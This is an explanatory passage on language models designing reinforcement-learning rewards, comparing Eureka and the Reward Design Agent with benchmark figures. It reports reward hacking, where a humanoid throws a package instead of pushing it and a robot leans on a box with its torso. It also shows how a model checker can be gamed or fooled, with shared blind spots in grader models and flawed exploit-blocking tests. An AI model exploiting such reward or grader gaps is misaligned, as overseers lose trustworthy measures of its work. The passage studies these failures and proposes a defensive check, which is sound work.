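Language models can also write the reward. Eureka, a 2023 system by Ma and colleagues, asked a model for several reward programs, trained a simulated robot on each, kept the best, and gave the model statistics from training so that it could write better programs. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that these statistics can fail to show what the robot did. In one task, a humanoid was supposed to push a package to a target with steady contact, but when trained with Eureka's reward, it threw the package there.

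The Reward Design Agent (RDA) uses GPT-5 to split an instruction into subtasks and write a reward for each. After training, GPT-5 scores each subtask from videos of the robot and revises the reward. In the package task, the robot at first leaned on the box with its torso. RDA then multiplied the reward for moving the box by a measure of contact with both hands, much like a validity gate. The score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, although the package had reached the target reliably since an early round.

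In the table, "alignment" is GPT-4.1's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well videos match the instruction. "Success" is the benchmark's own test of whether the robot reached the goal.

| Reward | Alignment, 12 tabletop tasks | Success, 12 tabletop tasks | Alignment, 4 humanoid tasks | Success, 4 humanoid tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
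| Written by people | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16–0.25 | 0.05–0.08 |

(The paper's text and chart give different figures for people's rewards on the humanoid tasks.)

On two test tasks, adding the step of watching the videos to a version of Eureka raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82, while dividing the instruction into subtasks added only 0.02. The method takes a lot of computation, because five rounds with eight candidate rewards require 40 training runs. *RF-Agent* (2026), which searches a tree of possible rewards, also takes a lot of computation. Searching is hard to avoid, because *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) found that the average generated reward fails.

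Picking the best of many generated rewards also risks over-optimisation in the choice of reward. RDA keeps the reward whose videos GPT-5 scores highest, and another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, then supplies the alignment figures. If both models miss the same fault, the search will favour rewards that produce it and the evaluation will not detect it. The benchmark's success test is independent of both models, and RDA did worse than Eureka on it in the humanoid tasks. RDA's advantage on those tasks therefore depends on GPT-4.1's scores. The success results don't show that Eureka's rewards are better, though, because the test counts throwing the package as success.

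Rajan's attempts to repair weak tests show how unreliable a model can be as the only checker. A language model wrote new tests, but 62% of them failed the correct fix and so would have penalized honest work. A second model judged whether the tests blocked known exploits. Of its approvals that could be checked by running the tests, 30 of 61 were wrong. In later work, Rajan accepted a test only if, when run, it passed the correct fix and failed the wrong one. This method produced tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes.

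The same approach works for a generated reward. Before any training, the reward should correctly rank a set of hand-written attempts, and a person should choose both the attempts and the trusted measure. For the speed-up agent, this test requires six short programs and a few minutes of computing.
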